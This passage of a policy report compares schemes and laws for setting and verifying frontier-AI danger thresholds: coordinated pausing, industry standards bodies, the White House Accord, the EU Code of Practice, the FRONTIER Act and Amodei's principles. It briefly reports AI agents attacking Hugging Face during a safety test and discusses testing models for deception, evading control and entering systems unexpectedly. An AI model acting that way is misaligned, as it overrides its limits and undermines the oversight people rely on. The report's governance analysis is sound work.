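The developers could require a second auditor to confirm each failure before anyone pauses. If the two auditors' errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given year would fall to about 1%. But if each test catches nine in ten dangerous models, a rule that requires both to agree would catch only about eight in ten. It may be better to pause after the first failure and have the second auditor check the result quickly. Alaga and Schuett similarly suggested that a developer could bring in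 more auditors during the pause to repeat the tests.

An auditor would also need to know that the model it tested was the one the developer released. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one the public received. An auditor could compare the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Developers often update models after release, so the auditor would need to repeat the check.

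Nobody had tried coordinated pausing when Alaga and Schuett wrote about it, and they acknowledged that its benefits were plausible but not backed by evidence. Their proposal is most useful for separating decisions that later schemes often treat as one, especially the decision that a model is dangerous and the decision that work can resume.

### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a permanent organisation whose members would include AI developers and outside evaluators. It would coordinate tests of frontier models, produce standards based on those tests, and help manage the companies' safety frameworks and a coordinated response to dangerous results.

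Part of the argument is about communication. If six developers, six evaluators and three regulators each had to deal separately with every organisation outside their own group, they would need 72 relationships. Dealing with one central body instead would require only 15.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside organisations that were publicly known in September 2023 to evaluate large-scale AI risks. Only one of them, the Alignment Research Center, which housed ARC Evals, had AI developers among its known partners. The evaluators who worked with the leading companies seemed to concentrate on extreme risks and pay less attention to other widespread harms, such as those that arise when AI interacts with political or economic forces. A broader group of evaluators might therefore change which harm scenarios get a threshold, as well as how well they are measured.

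Membership gives evaluators more standing than a contract to run tests, because they could help decide which tests matter. It could also compromise them, since an evaluator that depends on developers for access and income might hesitate to press for a strict standard when those developers are fellow members. The consortium would therefore need rules on funding and conflicts of interest at least as much as it needed seats for evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended consulting interested parties and holding workshops before seeking funding for a final proposal.

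### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the closest existing body to an industry-wide club. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum therefore already includes most of the Western companies that would have to accept a shared threshold.

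The Forum publishes guidance on assessing capabilities, but its members still set their own thresholds, as the differences between OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 show. The guidance gives outside specialists an advisory role but no vote on the thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett suggested that the Forum could take on a larger role by requiring every member to report a model that failed its dangerous-capability tests, and to pause when the Forum reported that another member's model had failed. The Forum would pass on warnings but would not test models itself. They hoped that this would also reduce the legal risk, because each company would make its agreement with the Forum rather than with its competitors.

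Membership in the Forum has not given the companies a clear view of one another's safety decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI, one of the founders, complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It would have had much less reason to complain if the Forum had been checking its members against a shared threshold.

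### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new organisation to test the most advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerages under government oversight. According to TechCentral, the proposal came about a month after the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, which had shown that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight.

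AI companies would fund the body, and the US government would back it. It would test AI models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception or risky independent action. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

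At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would later have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis expected companies to take part in the voluntary stage partly for prestige, because being tested would mark a developer as important. Prestige may persuade companies to join, but it gives them no reason to delay a product after a bad result. Until the law required a pass, a developer could presumably release a model that had done badly.

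Thirty days is enough for automated tests, but a full exercise with human participants could take most of that time. A body that received a model shortly before launch might have to either report an incomplete result or ask for more time.

The larger problem is that a review before release comes after the developer has trained and used the model. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test. A standards body that saw models only in the last month before release could not have prevented the attack.

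Hassabis's plan offers outsiders a stronger position on paper than any other scheme from the companies, because independent experts would have a majority of the votes. Their independence would depend on who appointed them and whether they could hold shares in the companies or do paid work for them. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions for embedded evaluators, for instance, would exclude organisations with other significant business at frontier developers. A board of technical experts would be better suited to choosing tests than to deciding how much danger the public should accept. The panels that did best in the 2024 survey included civil society and people whom AI might affect, but Hassabis's plan gives neither group a seat.

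The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Amodei agreed with its general direction, but he had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Hassabis did not explain how a body based in the United States would compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

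Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for cooperation in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the first detailed account of the plan, citing people familiar with it. The three companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

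Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which plan to set up a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting.

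The planned Authority would mainly support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and work out how to put the companies' existing voluntary commitments into practice. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) described this last task as setting practical benchmarks for the commitments.

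A shared threshold is most likely to emerge from those benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised safeguards for models that help novices with known biological weapons, so the Authority could give them a common test and cut-off. But a common benchmark would not settle whether helping someone deploy a weapon counts, or make the companies respond in the same way, so they could still have different thresholds.

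The Authority would need another threshold to decide which models are advanced enough to assess. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although the standards might later cover their models if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that this would create a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little influence over rules that might eventually apply to them. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected because he wanted each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

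The companies had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. Some wanted to add to the centre's tests but had not settled how to divide the work. If the Authority ran its own tests, companies would have a single measurement, but an organisation they had founded would be judging their models. Otherwise, evaluators such as METR would keep testing models, and the Authority would decide whether they were qualified.

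The Authority's power to certify auditors may matter more than any seat on its board. An auditor that needs its licence has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies behind the Authority, even if none of them pays the auditor directly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this pressure.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the Authority, along with Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. 李 noted that the working group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. Barnes's experience could improve the choice of tests. But she would be advising in a personal capacity, which would give METR no vote, and METR might later have to test models against standards she had helped to write. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen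 organisations.

FINRA is an imperfect model for such a body. US law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Stan reported that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Without government backing, the Authority would probably have to rely on contracts or members' concern for their reputations. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

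Government specialists may still influence the standards. The AI Security Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on technical standards and said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

### Coordination on pace and the antitrust problem

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The first of his three steps was to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could do alone. The second was coordination among AI companies in democracies, including on testing and auditing, but an agreement to slow down may be illegal.

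Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint commitment to pause could look like a restriction on supply, because companies that would otherwise compete to release better models would agree not to. Alaga and Schuett warned that US courts might not accept public benefit as a defence.

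They suggested several ways to lower the risk. Companies could make separate commitments without discussing them, keep commercially sensitive information from one another, and avoid punishing developers that stayed out. They could also consult the competition authorities first. An outside auditor could tell each developer about a failed test, so competitors would not have to discuss their plans with each other.

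This gives outside evaluators a legal use as well as a technical one. Developers who decide that a rival's model is too dangerous to release are judging a competitor's product. An evaluator with no stake in the market can make the same decision with less suspicion. But if every company signs the same contract with an auditor because it knows that the others will, a court might still see one agreement among competitors. Alaga and Schuett, who were not antitrust experts, recommended getting a specialist legal opinion.

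Lawmakers could instead grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries for matters of public importance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large AI companies' request for one a ruse. Whatever the companies' motives, an exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would be much easier to justify than one for agreeing on release dates. A shared threshold falls somewhere between the two, because agreeing on the test doesn't restrict any company's output but agreeing to pause after a bad result does.

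By November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary action was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than its competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that large developers could absorb the cost of such rules but smaller ones could not, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

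### OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and be required to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wanted the requirement for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing. The idea developed from a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

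OpenAI's thresholds differ from those for biological weapons or cyberattacks because they concern general ability. The company proposed measuring it mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If the text has N pieces, and p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then

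perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave the four pieces of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options.

This measure is attractive for a shared threshold because testers can calculate it easily, without experts to grade answers. But companies split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose another developer's model gives the same text the same overall probability of 1/256, but processes it as eight pieces. Its perplexity is 256^(1/8) = 2. If the companies had set the threshold at a perplexity below 3, the second model would have crossed it and the first would not, although both predicted the text equally well. They could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of pieces. They would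 also need to use the same text and make sure that neither model had seen it in training.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity was difficult to compare between developers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model much better at planning a long cyberattack by giving it more time to reason, without changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity might therefore work as a common signal that closer testing is due, but it would be a poor substitute for testing dangerous abilities directly.

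OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Outsiders could not verify them because OpenAI calculated them using internal code. An independent evaluator could largely solve both problems by keeping a test text secret, using it to calculate the perplexity of every developer's models in the same way, and announcing only whether a model had crossed the threshold. The results would be comparable, and competitors would not see sensitive numbers, which would also help with the antitrust problem.

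OpenAI named no such evaluator. It accepted that interpreting the standards would require "some degree of judgment" but did not say whose judgment, where the first threshold should be, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. It said that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he wanted public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block them.

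### The White House Accord

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 has a wider membership than the planned Standards Authority. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met administration officials on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. The commitments the White House announced after the meeting concern how companies control their models and contain no dangerous-capability threshold.

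According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up an in-house team and appoint an outside auditor to check the safety of its models. By the same date, they would announce a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended in critical areas, including whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance.

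Companies would hire auditors up to a month before the minimum standards had to be in place, so some auditors might start work without a finished standard to check against. That could be useful if the companies let them help write the standard. But if each company wrote its own standard, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its rules without learning whether they were as strict as a competitor's.

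The Accord could still provide some of what a shared threshold would need. Six large companies, including two whose chief executives had opposed new regulation, have agreed to let outsiders monitor the safety of their models. If the companies later accepted a common threshold, auditors would already be in place to check whether a model had crossed it. For now, the auditor would examine any case in which a model entered a system it was not supposed to reach, but the White House announced no pause, delay or penalty that would follow.

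### Who does what in each scheme

The table uses the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing, because it gives outsiders the most power without a new law.

| Scheme | Who writes the threshold | Who measures | Who votes | Who pays | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | The auditor, with input from developers | The auditor | The auditor alone decides when work resumes | Developers, who commission the auditor | All participating developers pause work on similar models |
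| International consortium, 2023 | The consortium, through the standards it produces | Outside evaluators, whom the consortium coordinates | Developers and evaluators are both members | Founders would seek funding | A coordinated response to the risk |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each developer, with the Forum's guidance on methods | Each developer and any evaluators it chooses | Member developers | Member developers | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |
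| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | The standards body | The standards body | A board with a majority of independent experts | AI companies | Nothing binding at first; later, no deployment in the United States |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | The Authority may set benchmarks for existing commitments | Outside testers, and possibly the Authority | Membership undecided | Presumably the member companies | Enforcement powers not yet set out |
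| OpenAI's capability thresholds, November 2026 | Developers, by agreement | No verifier named | No voting arrangement named | No funding arrangement named | The developer must show sufficient safeguards before going further |
| White House Accord | No capability threshold in the announced commitments | An internal team and an external auditor at each company | A committee of each company's board reviews compliance | Each company hires its own auditor | No consequence announced |

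## What laws and public codes say about who sets and checks thresholds

A company can leave a voluntary scheme much more easily than it can escape a law. A law could also specify who sets a danger threshold, who checks whether a model has crossed it, and what an outsider can force the developer to do. Companies' own schemes mostly leave these questions open. So far, lawmakers have written far more about checking than about where the threshold should be.

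### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Many of today's safety frameworks stem from the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

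The companies kept the power to set their own thresholds. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", according to the UK government. Under this wording, a company must listen to somebody, but it can decide whom to trust and when advice is appropriate. The wording does not mention independent evaluators.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* quotes a separate commitment on checking, under which each company would explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public helped to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company could therefore meet this commitment by saying that it involved no one. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms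 make voluntary safety commitments* noted that companies were still expected to share more detail with trusted bodies.

In a more ambitious ministerial statement, governments at the same summit agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said the countries would develop proposals with AI companies, civil society and academics before the next summit, in France. That plan gave outsiders a role in setting thresholds as well as checking them. More than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic still define even their most similar thresholds differently.

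### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, and the Act presumes that a model has it if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show that they comply with the Act by other means.

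The Code sets the list of dangers but not the thresholds. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This limits each company's choice of harm scenarios. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but a signatory cannot drop manipulation from the risks it assesses in Europe.

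For each risk, the company then defines its own tiers, or levels of danger, similar to the thresholds in a safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also justify the tiers, allow a safety margin and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Two signatories could meet all these requirements with very different cut-offs. The Code resembles the Seoul commitments in asking companies to describe whether, and by what process, governments and other external actors influence their decisions to proceed.

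The Code is much firmer on testing. It requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the company itself, to test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The exception for "similarly safe" models lets a company skip outside testing if it can show that the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been adequately assessed. The new model must not introduce materially different ways of causing harm, and its scores on relevant quick tests must be at most negligibly higher. The exception is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet, which is when outside testing matters most.

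A company can also go without outside testing if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the missing evaluation in its report to the Commission's AI Office. This exception could matter a lot because there are few evaluators, particularly if several companies release models in the same month. It also gives companies less reason to help the field grow than they would have if they could not release a model without an evaluator.

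The European Commission can stop a model's release, but an evaluator working under the Code cannot. The Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to carry them out, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This gives outsiders a recognised way to start an investigation, but the Commission decides how to respond.

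### Who wrote the Code

Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and government took part in the drafting. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The AI Office published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July.

The requirement for outside assessment changed between drafts of the Code. The November 2024 draft asked companies to enable independent experts to assess risks and safeguards "as appropriate", which gave companies wide discretion over how much assessment was needed. The March 2025 draft asked them to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release unless a model was sufficiently safe. The final Code keeps the duty before release but limits it to model evaluations. An evaluator can therefore report that a model passed a test without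 judging whether the company's tiers were sensible or its safeguards adequate.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained in spring 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafting. The providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. In explaining the process, the Commission said that providers were the Code's main addressees and promised to share workshop summaries with the other participants. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, inviting providers to take part in writing codes and allowing civil society, academics and independent experts to support the process.

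The order of events does not show that the workshops caused the final Code to focus on model evaluations. Companies may have argued for the narrower duty, or the chairs may have chosen it because model evaluation was easier to define. The complaint is still relevant to shared thresholds. Companies that must follow a rule can reasonably expect to discuss whether it is practical, but when the discussion is private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it covered anything else.

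### The American states

Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither state sets a common threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, describes regular use of independent evaluators as a step beyond the two states' requirements.

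This approach makes a company's promises public and gives the state a basis for penalising false statements or broken commitments. But it gives companies a reason to word those promises cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic had produced a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An auditor who checked a company against its compliance framework could find full compliance even if the company had broken a stricter promise in its other policy.

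Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If the auditors work from each developer's own framework, these audits will have the same limit as those under the White House Accord. An auditor could expose that a company broke its own rule, but would have no authority over a threshold that was set too high.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would submit a plan stating its standards for acceptable risk and how it would test for them. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The bodies would therefore help set thresholds as well as check them. Each body's standards would apply to all the developers it certified, but a developer could presumably choose another body with different standards.

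The bill AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and let people report misconduct. It contains no danger threshold, and a registered auditor could check a company against its own framework, a public standard or a private one. A register would still help in each case, because without one a company could hire an auditor with no relevant experience and describe the work as independent.

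### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for independent verification is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the latest action was the bill's referral to two House committees that same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

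The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition would cover far smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does.

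Its two main checks compare a developer with different things.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size, measured over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | An independent auditor hired by the company | A federally licensed verifier hired by the company |
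| What the checker compares | The company's conduct with its own framework | The company's framework and safeguards with a standard in the bill |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

A large developer would set its own thresholds, as it does now, and the annual auditor would report whether the developer had substantially followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. Very large developers would need both this auditor and the licensed verifier.

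The verifier would have the more important job of judging whether the framework itself is good enough. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Fathom, which supports the bill, describes this as one public standard for both companies and verifiers.

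A common standard of this kind is not the same as a shared threshold. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 billion. A verifier who compared only expected values would accept that risk, because the benefits are four times the expected cost. The bill does not require such a crude calculation, and regulations could demand more. But the example shows how much the decision depends on who estimates the benefits, whether deaths can be traded against money, and whether the people who would gain are also the ones at risk.

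Verifiers would also choose their own measurements. To get a licence, a verifier would send the Commerce Department a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explaining how it would keep them up to date. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, advised by expert panels, would approve the plan. This would give outside evaluators real influence over the indicator and perhaps the cut-off.

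Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this is better than writing technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice change. His argument is strong, given how quickly tests have stopped distinguishing between models. But two verifiers could apply different tests to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Developers would choose which verifier to hire, so competition could favour the more lenient one.

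The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. A verifier would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or it stopped being independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' capacity and independence.

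Fathom's Andrew Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for what happens in the real world. The bill makes them accountable mainly to the government, because it shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, but this much protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only thing keeping a verifier careful.

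### What a verifier could force a company to do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records reasonably needed for the assessment. The verifier would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unwelcome finding by delaying the report. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether those actions were adequate.

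A company that failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. That is a little over a fifth of average daily revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large, with $5 billion of revenue over three years, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The bill requires the company to describe its corrective action but leaves later regulations to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

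The strongest measure is an emergency order. If the verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. An order could therefore come much earlier than the reviews in Hassabis's plan, which would take place shortly before release. But the verifier can only make the Secretary decide whether to act, and the Secretary can decide not to.

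The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier is licensed, existing very large developers would have up to a year to hire one, so the first regular assessments might come more than 18 months after the bill became law.

An earlier version of the bill, as Cybersecurity Dive described it, would have required large developers to hire a verifier certified by the government's AI testing centre. That version drew objections to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill as introduced reserves the licensed verifier for very large developers and gives licensing to the Under Secretary.

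Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Uniformity would help if the national standard contained a clear threshold. Without one, overriding the states could remove one of the few places where lawmakers might try out stricter thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. That framework gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define thresholds, measure them or build the organisations that would assess companies.

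### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that government play a stronger role in setting the threshold. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general power to pace development.

Under the rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would share sensitive findings with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies or third parties they licensed would test models for risks in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a model's release, training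 or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the proposal, reports that under the pacing principle Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and matching safety requirements. He suggested CAISSI, the US testing centre, for this role. The agency could block a model that passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, the Secretary would first have to find that a catastrophic risk was present or impending.

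This division of work gives the value judgement to a public body and much of the technical work to evaluators. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors, could come from the government or from licensed private organisations. They would have access similar to an employee's and could tell the agency whether a company was following the rules, but they would not vote on the rules. Legislation that nobody has yet written would determine whether the agency consulted them when it set a threshold.

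The speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days voluntarily. Fourteen days might barely be enough for the UK AI Security Institute's automated tests, but an exercise with human participants could need the longer period.

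Mowshowitz supported the principles but asked who would decide what a risk assessment had to contain and whether it was good enough. He worried that a company could follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose, and that mandatory tests would achieve little unless a bad result had consequences. The proposed blocking power partly answers this objection. But the agency would need its own technical staff to use that power well, or it would depend on the companies and evaluators it is meant to oversee.

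Other critics think it is too permissive to allow models past a danger threshold if they have safeguards. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under a permanent ban, an evaluator would still have to determine which models were too powerful, but better safeguards would not make those models acceptable.

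Amodei wanted federal rules to set a minimum in most areas, with states free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the regulations. That would give a developer a reason to act on an evaluator's warning even if its model had not reached an official threshold.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have promised to give AI regulation more attention. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto what they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate.

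### The call by 21 countries and the European Commission

A national threshold does not settle what happens when a developer in another country crosses it. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also called for qualified external experts to assess the models, with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

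The statement called on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model, so without access to trusted evaluation they would have to rely on claims from a foreign company or government.

It also proposed that members of the United Nations consider a new body to set standards and verify that states and companies comply with them. The body would call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, but the proposal attaches no other consequence to a crossing. The proposal revives the aim of the Seoul ministerial statement and adds a permanent organisation that could respond to a crossing. States would presumably agree the thresholds, and outside experts would help establish whether a model had reached one.

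The statement is not binding, and the countries with the most influence over frontier developers did not sign it. The non-signatories include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. However, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency.

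## Whether evaluators should help draw the line or only measure against it

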